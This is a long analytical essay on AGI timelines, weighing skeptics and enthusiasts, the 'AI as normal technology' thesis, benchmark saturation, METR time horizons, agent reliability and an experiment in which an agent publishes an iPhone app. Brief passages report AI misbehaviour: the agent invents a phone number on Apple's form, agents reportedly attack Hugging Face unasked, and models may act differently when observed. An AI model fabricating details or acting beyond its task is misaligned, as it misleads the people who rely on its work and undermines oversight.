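Even without identifying a specific deficit, a skeptic can deny that the success of present methods so far shows they lead to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued this way against the AI of the 1960s, comparing it to climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber gets closer to the moon and could report steady progress all the way up, without having begun to solve the problem of getting there.

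Muehlhauser (2016), who studied the history of AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, reports that a 1982 Fortune article described the "first-step fallacy" as a mistake AI researchers had often made. They would get a simple system to work, try to extend it, and run into a combinatorial explosion. Suppose a program plans by checking every possible sequence of actions and has ten options at each step. It must check 100,000 sequences to plan five steps and 10^20 to plan twenty. A computer a million times faster would let it plan only six steps further ahead.

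Early success with a method is weak evidence that it will reach the final goal if the goal contains a difficulty that the early task lacked, or if the resources needed for further progress grow faster than anyone can supply them. The evidence is stronger when the method keeps working on harder tasks with a manageable increase in resources. Early chess programs searched through possible moves, and better search on faster machines beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Those programs were a first step toward champion chess, but they did little to bring anyone closer to a machine that could run an office.

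Karpathy gave Patel a more recent example. From about 2013, many researchers, including some at the early OpenAI, trained agents on video games, hoping this would lead to general agents. He now thinks this was a misstep. His own project at OpenAI, an agent that used a keyboard and mouse to operate web pages, came too early as well, because an agent acting almost at random hardly ever earned a reward to learn from. Today's computer-using agents start from a language model, which researchers didn't have then.

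Current AI looks better by this standard than the AI Dreyfus attacked. Systems built on the same basic kind of network have handled harder mathematics and longer programming tasks year after year, while the programs of the 1960s soon got stuck outside their simplified problems. Marcus replies that the benefit of scale is only an observed trend. In R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he compares it to Moore's law, the decades-long growth in the number of transistors on a chip, and says the benefit of scale has already begun to fade.

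Developers have also kept adding new methods, such as reinforcement learning. If the next ones come quickly, it will hardly matter that the original method was not enough. A skeptic who expects slow progress must therefore also believe that the missing ideas will take a long time to find. Skeptics usually develop this part of their case the least. Karpathy told Patel that the problems were tractable and that his ten-year estimate was an intuition from about 15 years of watching predictions succeed and fail.

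### Failed predictions on both sides

Enthusiasts have mostly been wrong about dates. In 1957 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 his fellow pioneer Marvin Minsky expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would set off an explosive development in science by 1978, and by 1970 he had moved his date for an "ultraintelligent machine" to 1994, give or take ten years.

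Some famous examples of early overoptimism about AI are unfair, however. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable of any work a man can do within twenty years, but Muehlhauser found that Simon also expected, in the same passage, that people would keep an economic advantage in many jobs. Minsky vehemently denied having told a journalist in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. Many computer scientists were also less hopeful. In a 1972 survey of 67 of them, 27 percent expected adult human-level AI within twenty years, while 42 percent correctly thought it would take more than fifty.

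Self-driving cars are the best-known recent case. In April 2019 Elon Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla began its service in Austin in June 2025, with a small number of cars and an employee in each. Waymo, which began as a Google project in 2009, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Driving fits Marcus's account well because most of it is routine and the rare situations are the hard part.

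Skeptics have more often been wrong about what a task requires. Three of their predictions were specific enough to fail:

- In 1961 the librarian Mortimer Taube argued that translation requires intuition, which computers cannot have. By the late 2010s, free online services were translating everyday text well enough for millions of people to use them.
- In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no program built only for chess would ever beat every human player, and that one able to do so would have general intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in 1997, did nothing but play chess.
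- In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that no system trained on text alone, however powerful, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, language models were answering that question correctly.

In each case, a skeptic assumed that a task required a humanlike ability, and engineers then found another way to do it. These cases are a good reason to distrust arguments like "AI lacks understanding, so it will never do X". Dreyfus was more careful. He often wrote that something was impossible for a digital computer, but Muehlhauser found that he meant a computer programmed with the techniques of the day. Muehlhauser judges Dreyfus's 1965 critique largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

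Skeptics have also misjudged timing. Marcus warned in August 2023 that generative AI might be a financial dud, and admitted in November 2026 that the high valuations had lasted much longer than he expected. Such cases are a poor basis for scoring either side, because people remember the boldest claims. Even in the larger collection of 65 published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, about 70 percent came from three groups of people.

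### Changing the criteria

Enthusiasts often accuse skeptics of redefining intelligence whenever a machine passes a test. Chess is the standard example. Many early AI researchers believed that understanding great chess playing would mean understanding the core of human intellect, yet few people called Deep Blue intelligent after it won. Skeptics reply that chess was always a poor proxy. They have a point, since anyone in 1957 could have noticed that some brilliant players are unexceptional at everything else, and that many brilliant people play badly. Enthusiasts had also done much to promote chess as a test of intelligence.

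Skeptics, in turn, accuse people who say AGI has arrived of changing what the term means. Marcus and two co-authors make this argument in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, from February 2026. They cite a 2007 definition by the researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which requires an agent to achieve its goals across a broad range of environments. They say that success on a fixed set of tests does not meet this definition. In one example from R&D World, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had been achieved, but he meant an agent that creates a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars. He put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

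People sometimes have good reasons to revise a criterion, so it helps to ask whether they stated the new one before they knew the result. Someone who chooses a test afterward can always find one that the system fails or one that it passes, so the choice isn't evidence about the system. Someone who cited low ARC-AGI scores as proof of a deficit also can't dismiss high scores as irrelevant.

Marcus does fairly well on this standard. He was writing about generalization in 1998, and at the end of 2024 he and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, bet on ten specific tasks. As of September 2026, he knew of no AI that had done any of them. His reaction to Astra is more questionable. While solving the ARC-AGI puzzles, the model wrote compact symbolic descriptions of each environment. Marcus, who had campaigned for symbolic methods for years, called this "extraordinarily" vindicating,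 but he admitted that he knew little about how Astra worked. He has a strong claim to have been right if OpenAI built special symbolic machinery into it, but if an ordinary network learned to write such descriptions through more training, the result favors his opponents.

LeCun stated his general claim about text long before today's models appeared, so he did not invent it to explain away their success. But he chose the table example himself, and the models passed that test. He could fairly answer that a model may produce the right words about a table without being able to predict how a real cup will slide. A physical test, such as clearing an unfamiliar kitchen, would be better. He would need to say in advance how long he expects robots built on language models to keep failing it.

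## The case that society will absorb AI slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on the economy and society to take decades to arrive. They call slow change their median outcome but give no probability for it.

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly. Their argument therefore depends little on the limits that LeCun and Marcus see in present methods. They emphasize the many steps between a better model and a changed society. They say benefits and harms come from using AI, so people have many chances to shape them along the way.

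Much policy depends on whether they are right. Narayanan told the magazine Persuasion in 2026 that if the transformation took only a year or two, ordinary measures such as retraining would be too slow, and governments could only prepare for mass joblessness. He thinks those measures can work if the change takes decades, though he conceded that researchers and policymakers took well over ten years to catch up with social media.

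### Four stages and their speed limits

Narayanan and Kapoor adapted their account from the theory of how innovations spread. Narayanan's slides for a World Bank conference, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages:

| Stage | What happens | Usual evidence | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers find new methods that make models more capable | Benchmarks | Herding around popular ideas |
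| Innovation | Companies turn models into products | Trials of whether users work better | Unreliability in real use |
| Early adoption | Individuals start using the products | Surveys | Learning curves, safety |
| Adaptation | Organizations, laws and norms change | Economic indicators | Slow institutions |

Invention slows when researchers concentrate on the same ideas. AI researchers sidelined neural networks for decades, and Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the field is now similarly fixed on the Transformer. Scott Alexander quotes this passage in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), his reply for the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. When a reader pressed the point, the group answered that AI methods become about twice as efficient every year, so the field can hardly be stagnant. Efficiency is a better measure than the number of new ideas because it tracks results.

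A product built on a capable model can still be unreliable. The hospital software company Epic had a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alarms.

Individuals then have to learn what a product is good for. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users used them on any given day, according to the guide.

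Organizations and laws change less predictably than individual habits, because many parties have to agree. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the problems the delay causes.

Suppose, for illustration, that the four stages take 4, 4, 8 and 16 years, or 32 in total. An AI that made invention instantaneous would save only four of those years. Real stages overlap and feed back into one another, so the total means little. But the example shows why Narayanan and Kapoor can say their argument would hold even with an arbitrarily large speedup in AI methods. To rebut it, an opponent must show that AI will shorten the later stages too.

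Narayanan applies similar reasoning to single jobs. He told Persuasion that software engineering, like most mental work, consists of deciding what to build, building it, and delivering it, each of which takes about a third of the effort. Delivery includes checking the work, maintaining it, and answering for it when it fails. If AI did the building instantly and left the rest unchanged, an engineer would work 1.5 times as fast. In practice, he says, deciding and delivering have grown to fill the time saved, and companies employ more software engineers than before.

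Yascha Mounk, the interviewer, asked whether that only reflects the present stage of the technology, since agents might learn to choose problems and check results within a few years. The objection has some force, because Narayanan's division describes where the human work is now. If AI could also decide and deliver, humans would be needed only so that someone could be held responsible. That need may persist, however. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Narayanan notes that projections still show the profession growing for decades, and that nobody seems to have identified an ability that explains why.

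### Learning from costly mistakes

Narayanan and Kapoor also think some progress in AI itself has to wait for adoption. They believe AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing.

AI can learn by trial and error very quickly when mistakes do no harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, became better at chess than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which better cars can handle more roads and collect better data, which improves them further. That loop has taken more than two decades because a mistake can kill someone, so companies could expand only a little at a time. Other knowledge requires experiments on people or organizations, such as drug trials and changes in economic policy. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that societies will let AI developers scale up such experiments quickly,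 and they don't think societies should.

Alexander replies in the AI Futures Project post that teenagers learn to drive in a few months, and some are passable after ten or twenty hours. He thinks self-driving cars took decades because AI needs far more data than a person does, and he sees no reason why it always will. He says the same of social knowledge, since ChatGPT already has hundreds of millions of conversations a day to learn from. One reader objected that people may be born with some of the skills used in driving. Alexander's side answered that someone learning a thousandth task can draw on the previous 999, and that a sufficiently general AI could do the same. Ajeya Cotra's argument also depends on this transfer of skills.

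His reply works better for driving than for medicine. A learner that needs less data can manage with fewer trials, but each trial still takes just as long. To find out whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years, even a brilliant researcher must wait five years or find an earlier sign that predicts the result. Experiments in AI research are much quicker and don't put patients at risk, so this limit is weakest in the field that matters most to enthusiasts.

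### The electric factory

Narayanan and Kapoor's favorite precedent is the electrification of factories. IDEO's *Management Strategies for Normal Technologies*, which draws on their essay, repeats their point that electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Edison's first generating station. The comparison goes back to a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David, which *New technologies take time to reach the productivity stats* summarizes. David wanted to explain why computers seemed to be in use everywhere but to have little effect on the same statistics.

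In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried its power to the machines, so every machine had to stand where a belt could reach it. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shaft, belts and layout, which improved output only modestly. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. But this required new buildings and routines, and engineers first had to work out what a good electric factory looked like.

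A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles a factory owner who installed an electric motor but kept the old drive shaft. Steam power was also slow to raise productivity. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) describes, found that the gains came only after 1830, partly because the industries that used steam were at first a small share of the economy.

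The analogy implies a delay only to the extent that firms have to reorganize. It would fail if companies could get the "drop-in remote workers" that many enthusiasts expect. It would also fail if companies built around AI from the start drove out older ones before they could adapt, a possibility Mounk raised with Narayanan. Unlike an electric motor, a sufficiently capable AI could also do the reorganizing itself, by redesigning a firm's procedures and writing the software to run them. Much office work could change without new buildings, though robots and data centers would still take time to build.

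Paul Krugman thinks electrification is a good precedent but would give two others equal weight. The great postwar boom in productivity did not come from radical new technologies, and the boom that computers brought in the 1990s faded disappointingly early. If AI follows the computer boom, its gains could be brief as well as late. These cases are so few and so different that the forty-year figure is a poor guide to how long AI will take. The need to reorganize is a better reason to expect delay, because anyone can check whether it also applies to AI.

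### Alexander's reply

Alexander thinks AI is already spreading fast, and that Narayanan and Kapoor miss this because they look at the most cautious users. To use a sepsis predictor, a hospital had to buy it, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can type a treatment plan into ChatGPT and ask what is missing, often without the hospital knowing. Alexander, who is a doctor, cites a study in which 76 percent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

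In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which about 12 percent of doctors in 2024 said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11 percent the year before. The surveys used different questions, which suggests that neither figure alone is a good measure of how deeply doctors rely on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that deployment is not the same as diffusion. Companies can give hundreds of millions of people access overnight, but diffusion depends on how much those people use AI, and for what. They concede that instant access has removed one source of delay and probably made diffusion slightly faster.

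Alexander has a better argument than the number of users, which is that he expects the boldest adopters to set the pace. The ones that matter most in *AI 2027* are AI companies, governments and armed forces, and those three could adopt AI very fast even if the average adopter is slow. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave military AI out of their analysis, so they have no answer about armed forces. Companies also don't always wait until a system is safe. In July 2025 the social network X released an update of its chatbot Grok that called itself "MechaHitler". X briefly took it down, and millions of people kept asking it questions after it returned.

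The two sides also disagree about how far AI can surpass people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans, especially teams with simple software tools, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Enormous amounts of calculation help in chess, but they think chance limits how well anyone can forecast an election, and that good human teams are already close to that limit.

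Alexander accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to put them at the human level. Forecasting improved after the psychologist Philip Tetlock began studying it in the 1980s and identified unusually accurate forecasters, and again when websites began combining many people's estimates. An observer in 1980 might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits. One reader of the AI Futures Project post replied that the greatest thinkers, from Aristotle to Einstein, seem roughly comparable even though the population has grown greatly. If so, the cause could be the size of the human brain, as another reader suggested, and brain size would not constrain a machine.

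Narayanan and Kapoor say that Alexander misread them. They think people become more capable as their tools, including AI, improve, so biology doesn't fix human ability. This is a fair point about people who work with AI, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If an AI and a person forecast better together than the person alone, Narayanan and Kapoor can count the gain as a human one. Comparing the AI alone with the pair is more informative. Once the person adds nothing, as in chess today, treating AI as a human tool no longer helps their case.

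### Self-improvement and outside bottlenecks

Alexander considers recursive self-improvement the main disagreement, and complains that the essay treats it as minor. In 2025, he expected it to begin within two to ten years. AI companies face little regulation and are very good at using AI, so he thinks the usual obstacles to adoption would hardly slow them. The systems they built could then help remove obstacles elsewhere, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

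Narayanan and Kapoor answer in the guide that better technical design cannot remove bottlenecks outside the system. Rewriting its own code does not let a model change a licensing law or give a court more judges. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier software had already made quick, while the slow parts stay slow. They think competition can cancel out the gains in law and science. For example, if lawyers on both sides can file twice as many motions, neither client is better off.

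Narayanan and Kapoor are right that self-improvement alone would leave these bottlenecks in place. But Alexander claims that a very capable system would work on removing them. It might design faster trials, draft a reform or help a company move to a country with looser rules. The reward for removing an obstacle would also grow with how much AI could do without it. Air traffic control suggests that a large reward isn't always enough, though no government has yet had a superhuman planner to help with the modernization. Narayanan and Kapoor admit in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

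By July 2026 this reservation had moved from the footnote into the main argument. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote to AI researchers in Seoul, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one brought about by recursive self-improvement. The guide had said that the framework would hold even then. But Narayanan still argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

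It may be impossible to tell when this condition has been met. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually, and Alexander agrees that there will be no sudden jump, pointing out that even a very steep exponential curve is continuous. If progress follows such a curve, one side could say that the exception had arrived while the other was still waiting for a sudden jump.

### Whether anything could refute the thesis

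Narayanan and Kapoor say that their thesis seems "almost tautological" to people who share it. They say its core is the causal chain from capability to impact, rather than any particular forecast. It is hard to deny that AI changes hospitals only when hospitals use it. Harm is a partial exception, since OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any customer asking them to. But the chain could hold whether the transformation takes five years or fifty. The claim that AI will take decades to transform society is separate, and evidence can count against it.

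The word "normal" rules out little by itself. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that Narayanan had described a foreseeable future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI. If that future counts as normal, almost any future short of an AI takeover might too.

Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against seeking a compromise between their view and that of *AI 2027*. They regard the two as whole worldviews, and say that if their own is wrong, it is more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. Yet the stages they describe suggest that they could be right about some industries and badly wrong about others. The speed limits differ so much between fields that AI could transform software and scientific research within a few years while courts and hospitals take decades.

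Alexander could not get them to name a probability or a date for transformative AI. He guessed 50 to 100 years from their comparison with the gap between industrialization and electrification. They decline to write scenarios for 2035 or 2045 because they think human choices could lead to very different futures. They do predict that 2027 will look much like 2025, but this does little to distinguish their view from *AI 2027*, which also expects AI to behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives.

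## Do test scores show what AI can do in practice?

Both sides expect the next year or so to look fairly ordinary from the outside, so they argue largely about test scores, which change faster than the economy. The scores have risen because the systems have improved. But most tests consist of tasks that someone could specify exactly and a computer could grade, and most paid work is not like that. A score can therefore overstate how well a system would do in an office, but it can also understate what the system could do with a larger budget and a little help.

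### Why benchmarks wear out

A benchmark has construct validity if it measures the ability that people take it to measure. It is saturated when the top systems score so high that it no longer separates them. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026), five well-known tests, including SWE-bench, ARC-AGI and METR's task suite, have acquired successors in the past two years. The paper quotes Anthropic's statement that its model Mythos Preview "saturates many of our most concrete, objectively-scored evaluations".

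Training is part of the reason, because a task precise enough for a computer to grade is also precise enough to train on. Some platforms are used for both testing and training. Even when developers never see the test questions, the training exercises may closely resemble them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the recent speedup in AI progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautions that progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

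A score also depends on the harness, the software that connects a model to the test. GPT-6 Astra scored 63 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the Standard harness and 99 percent with the Provider Adapter harness. Only the Standard score allows a fair comparison with other companies' models. The Provider Adapter score better shows what Astra can do with good support. The difference between the two scores does not show progress over time.

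It is also not known how much ability an extra point represents. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts benchmarks with thermometers, on which one more degree always means the same amount of heat. A small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large advance in ability, and a large rise can reflect a small advance.

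Some tests are faulty. τ-bench tests how well AI agents handle customer service requests, such as refunds and changed bookings. Researchers found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys, which make a correct, confident agent look mistaken and overconfident. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared agents' results on the full set with their results on the 26 sound tasks. Every agent looked more accurate on the sound tasks, and most also looked better at judging their own work.

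SWE-bench scores can overstate what AI can do in practice. The benchmark tests whether models can repair real open-source programs, and any repair that passes a set of automatic tests counts as a success. But the people who maintain those programs would reject most of the repairs that pass, as Kapoor and colleagues note in the essay version of their paper.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon avoids some of these problems because it expresses ability in hours of human work instead of points. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has five steps:

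1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can grade.
2. It pays skilled people to do them as fast as they can. A task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times, so one hour and four hours give two hours. Where METR lacks reliable times, it uses estimates or times from its own quality checks.
3. It gives the model tools, adjusts the setup on a few practice tasks, and then runs the model six times on each test task. Staff look for cheating and correct the scores.
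4. It fits a curve to the results, p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b). Here p is the chance of success, t is the task's length for a person, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.
5. It reads the horizons off the curve. The 50 percent horizon is h, and the 80 percent horizon is h·4^(−1/b), where the curve passes through 0.8.

METR times people who have never seen the project before, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could finish in two hours. Someone who knew the code might need much less time.

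Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives rounded values for the series up to February 2026, to which METR added Mythos Preview in May:

| Model | Released | 50 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
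| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 2026 | at least 16 hours |

The last two entries are much less certain than the others. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. GPT-5's estimate six months earlier was three hours, so the low end would mean a doubling every eight months and the high end a doubling about every six weeks. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

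METR had run short of hard tasks. To estimate a model's time horizon, the task length at which it fails half the time, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model fails, but its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that any value above 16 hours was unreliable. Changing the tasks also changes the horizon. GPT-5's rose from 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite to about 3 hours on the larger one, so a chart that mixes suites can show progress where none occurred.

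### The trend and the numbers

The estimated growth rate is more robust than the estimate of any single time horizon. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis, treating METR's human completion times as rough estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

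If an error doubled all of METR's estimates of how long people take on each task, every model's time horizon would double too, and the ratios between models would stay the same. But if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, long tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent growth would look slower than it is.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) questions whether equal multiples of task length mean equal progress. Using 228 tasks and 26 models, he dropped METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

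Even a perfect trend would describe only one kind of task. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* draws on METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work: they involve no cooperation or competition, few require care with a scarce resource, and mistakes seldom carry a penalty. He concludes that the graph is almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace office workers. This goes too far, since METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from very different levels. But METR also found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when graders judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

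On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

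These are only two tasks, and experts may be hard to please in their own field. Still, an AI would have to design good experiments to take over AI research.

### Small errors in long jobs

A system that is 99 percent reliable at each step has only a 37 percent chance of completing a 100-step task. At 99.9 percent reliability, the chance rises to 90 percent. A system could reach 99.9 percent by making a tenth as many errors, or by making just as many and correcting nine out of ten, so Cotra's emphasis on self-correction makes sense.

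The number of steps a system can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the length of job it can handle. If the error rate halved at regular intervals, that length would grow exponentially on METR's chart.

The same reasoning can test whether errors accumulate this way. If models failed at a constant rate per minute of human work, the 80 percent horizon would be 32 percent of the 50 percent horizon, or ln(1.25)/ln(2). On METR's older suite, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent horizon of about 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026). That implies an 80 percent horizon of about 93 minutes, but METR measured 27. The gap is smaller for GPT-5, whose 50 percent horizon of 137 minutes implies an 80 percent horizon of 44 minutes, while METR measured 25, as tdo (2025) reported in *tdko's Shortform*.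 From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the 50 percent horizon roughly doubled while the 80 percent horizon grew by two minutes.

One reading is that the newer model was more capable but hardly more dependable. Another is that tasks of the same length differ in kind, and a model fails some kinds no matter how short they are. METR's data support the second reading. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

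Results from real work are similar. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 percent of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. If the agents failed at a constant rate throughout a task, doubling the task length would square that figure, giving 21 percent, but OpenAI found 35 percent for tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates also varied by type of work, from 79 percent for monitoring training runs to 25 percent for writing certain kinds of code.

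Fithian's flat stretch may also have contributed to the stall. If 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for a model, a small gain in ability can quickly raise its 80 percent horizon to half an hour, but further increases will take more effort. A few faulty short tasks could also hold the horizon down. The stall did not last, and Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80 percent horizon of Mythos Preview at four hours.

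It matters to an employer which explanation is right. If an agent's failures cluster in certain kinds of work, people can do that work themselves, but if the failures are random, someone has to check everything the agent does.

### Measuring reliability directly

Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and three Princeton colleagues tried to measure this. They borrowed from aviation and nuclear engineering the idea that reliability has several parts, and defined twelve measures of it in four groups.

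| Part of reliability | What they measured | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs end alike, take similar steps and cost about the same | Outcomes vary; agents choose similar actions but in a different order |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives tool failures, altered data formats and reworded requests | Failures and formats do little harm; rewording still hurts many models |
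| Predictability | Whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate and separates its good answers from its bad ones | The match has improved; the separation has not on general tasks |
| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how badly | Fewer violations; wrong charges and refunds are the most common |

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked on the 26 sound τ-bench tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants that involves browsing the web and handling files. Each model attempted every task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions and made tools fail 20 percent of the time.

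The measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of an agent's runs on a task that succeed. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. Five failures also score 1, because the outcome is the same every time. Larger models often scored no higher on this measure than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a problem in more ways.

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that two years of rapid gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability, moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Their overall score is a weak basis for this claim. The score leaves out safety, which improved. Outcome consistency makes up only a ninth of it, the same share as similarity of steps or steadiness of cost, which may not matter to a user. Another two ninths come from robustness to failures and changed formats, where most models were already near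 the maximum and had little room to improve.

The separate findings are more persuasive. An agent that succeeds at a task once may well fail at it the next time, and on general tasks its confidence is still a poor guide to which answers need checking. The researchers say that an agent that unpredictably fails one task in ten can be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a human assistant.

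The study tested only one setup per benchmark, and its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate GPT-6 Astra. The paper also corrects a mistake in how an earlier version calculated consistency. An enthusiast could add that a capable enough agent will also be consistent, because one that succeeds 99 percent of the time at every task scores 0.96 on the paper's consistency measure.

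### Test horizons against office work

Naam argues that benchmarks overstate practical ability. From data that OpenAI and Google released about their own staff's use of AI, he calculates that agents reach 80 percent success only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes his upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and broken tools. He says estimates in METR's terms are 33 times as long as his figure for OpenAI's agents and 41 times as long as his figure for Google's.

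Part of this gap comes from Naam's method. METR had not measured those agents, so he inferred their horizons from a general index of capability. The four hours for Mythos Preview is 15 times OpenAI's sixteen minutes, though OpenAI's October agents were probably better than Mythos and would have scored higher. Another part comes from differences in how fast the humans work. Naam reports estimates that an expert in the relevant field may work up to ten times as fast as the people METR times, so sixteen minutes of an OpenAI researcher's work could correspond to well over two hours on METR's scale.

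A constant gap would weaken the enthusiasts' case only a little. If horizons double every four months, a 15-fold gap means a delay of about 16 months. Naam's more damaging claim is that the gap is widening, because the 80 percent horizon on OpenAI's real work grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend implies. But four months is a short period, and OpenAI's agents improved quickly on longer tasks. Their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23 to 46 percent between March and October.

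### An agent publishes an app

Kapoor and colleagues propose to supplement benchmarks with "open-world evaluations", in which researchers give an agent one long task in a real setting, step in when something irrelevant to the test blocks it, and read the record of what it did. In the first experiment of CRUX, their project for running such tests, they told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They were less interested in the programming than in the paperwork, which included security certificates, screenshots, a privacy policy and Apple's forms.

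The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, a program that lets a model use a computer for days at a time. The researchers took about eight hours to set up a virtual Mac and the accounts the agent needed, and did two dry runs. They also told the agent that they were evaluating it, reasoning that a model might fake good behavior under observation but could not fake a published app.

In about 45 minutes, the agent built a breathing-exercise app, wrote and posted the privacy policy, completed the forms and submitted everything. Apple approved the app ten days later. The researchers had to step in five times. Four of those times were unrelated to the agent's ability, because Apple requires a human at certain points and OpenClaw crashed once. The fifth time, the agent had forgotten where to find login details it already had. It asked for help, then found another way in by itself.

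Building and submitting the app cost $25. The whole experiment cost about $1,000 because the agent kept checking whether Apple had answered. Partway through, it found a cheaper way to check, unprompted, and cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

The agent also made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one. The finished app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its App Store screenshot has formatting errors. A test that recorded only Apple's decision would have missed these problems and overstated the agent's ability.

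But an ordinary benchmark could have scored the run as a failure. Without a person to get past Apple's login check, which is designed to keep software out, the agent would have stopped there. Agents on web benchmarks often meet similar barriers, such as puzzles meant to block bots. In such cases, a low score is weak evidence about whether the agent could have done the work.

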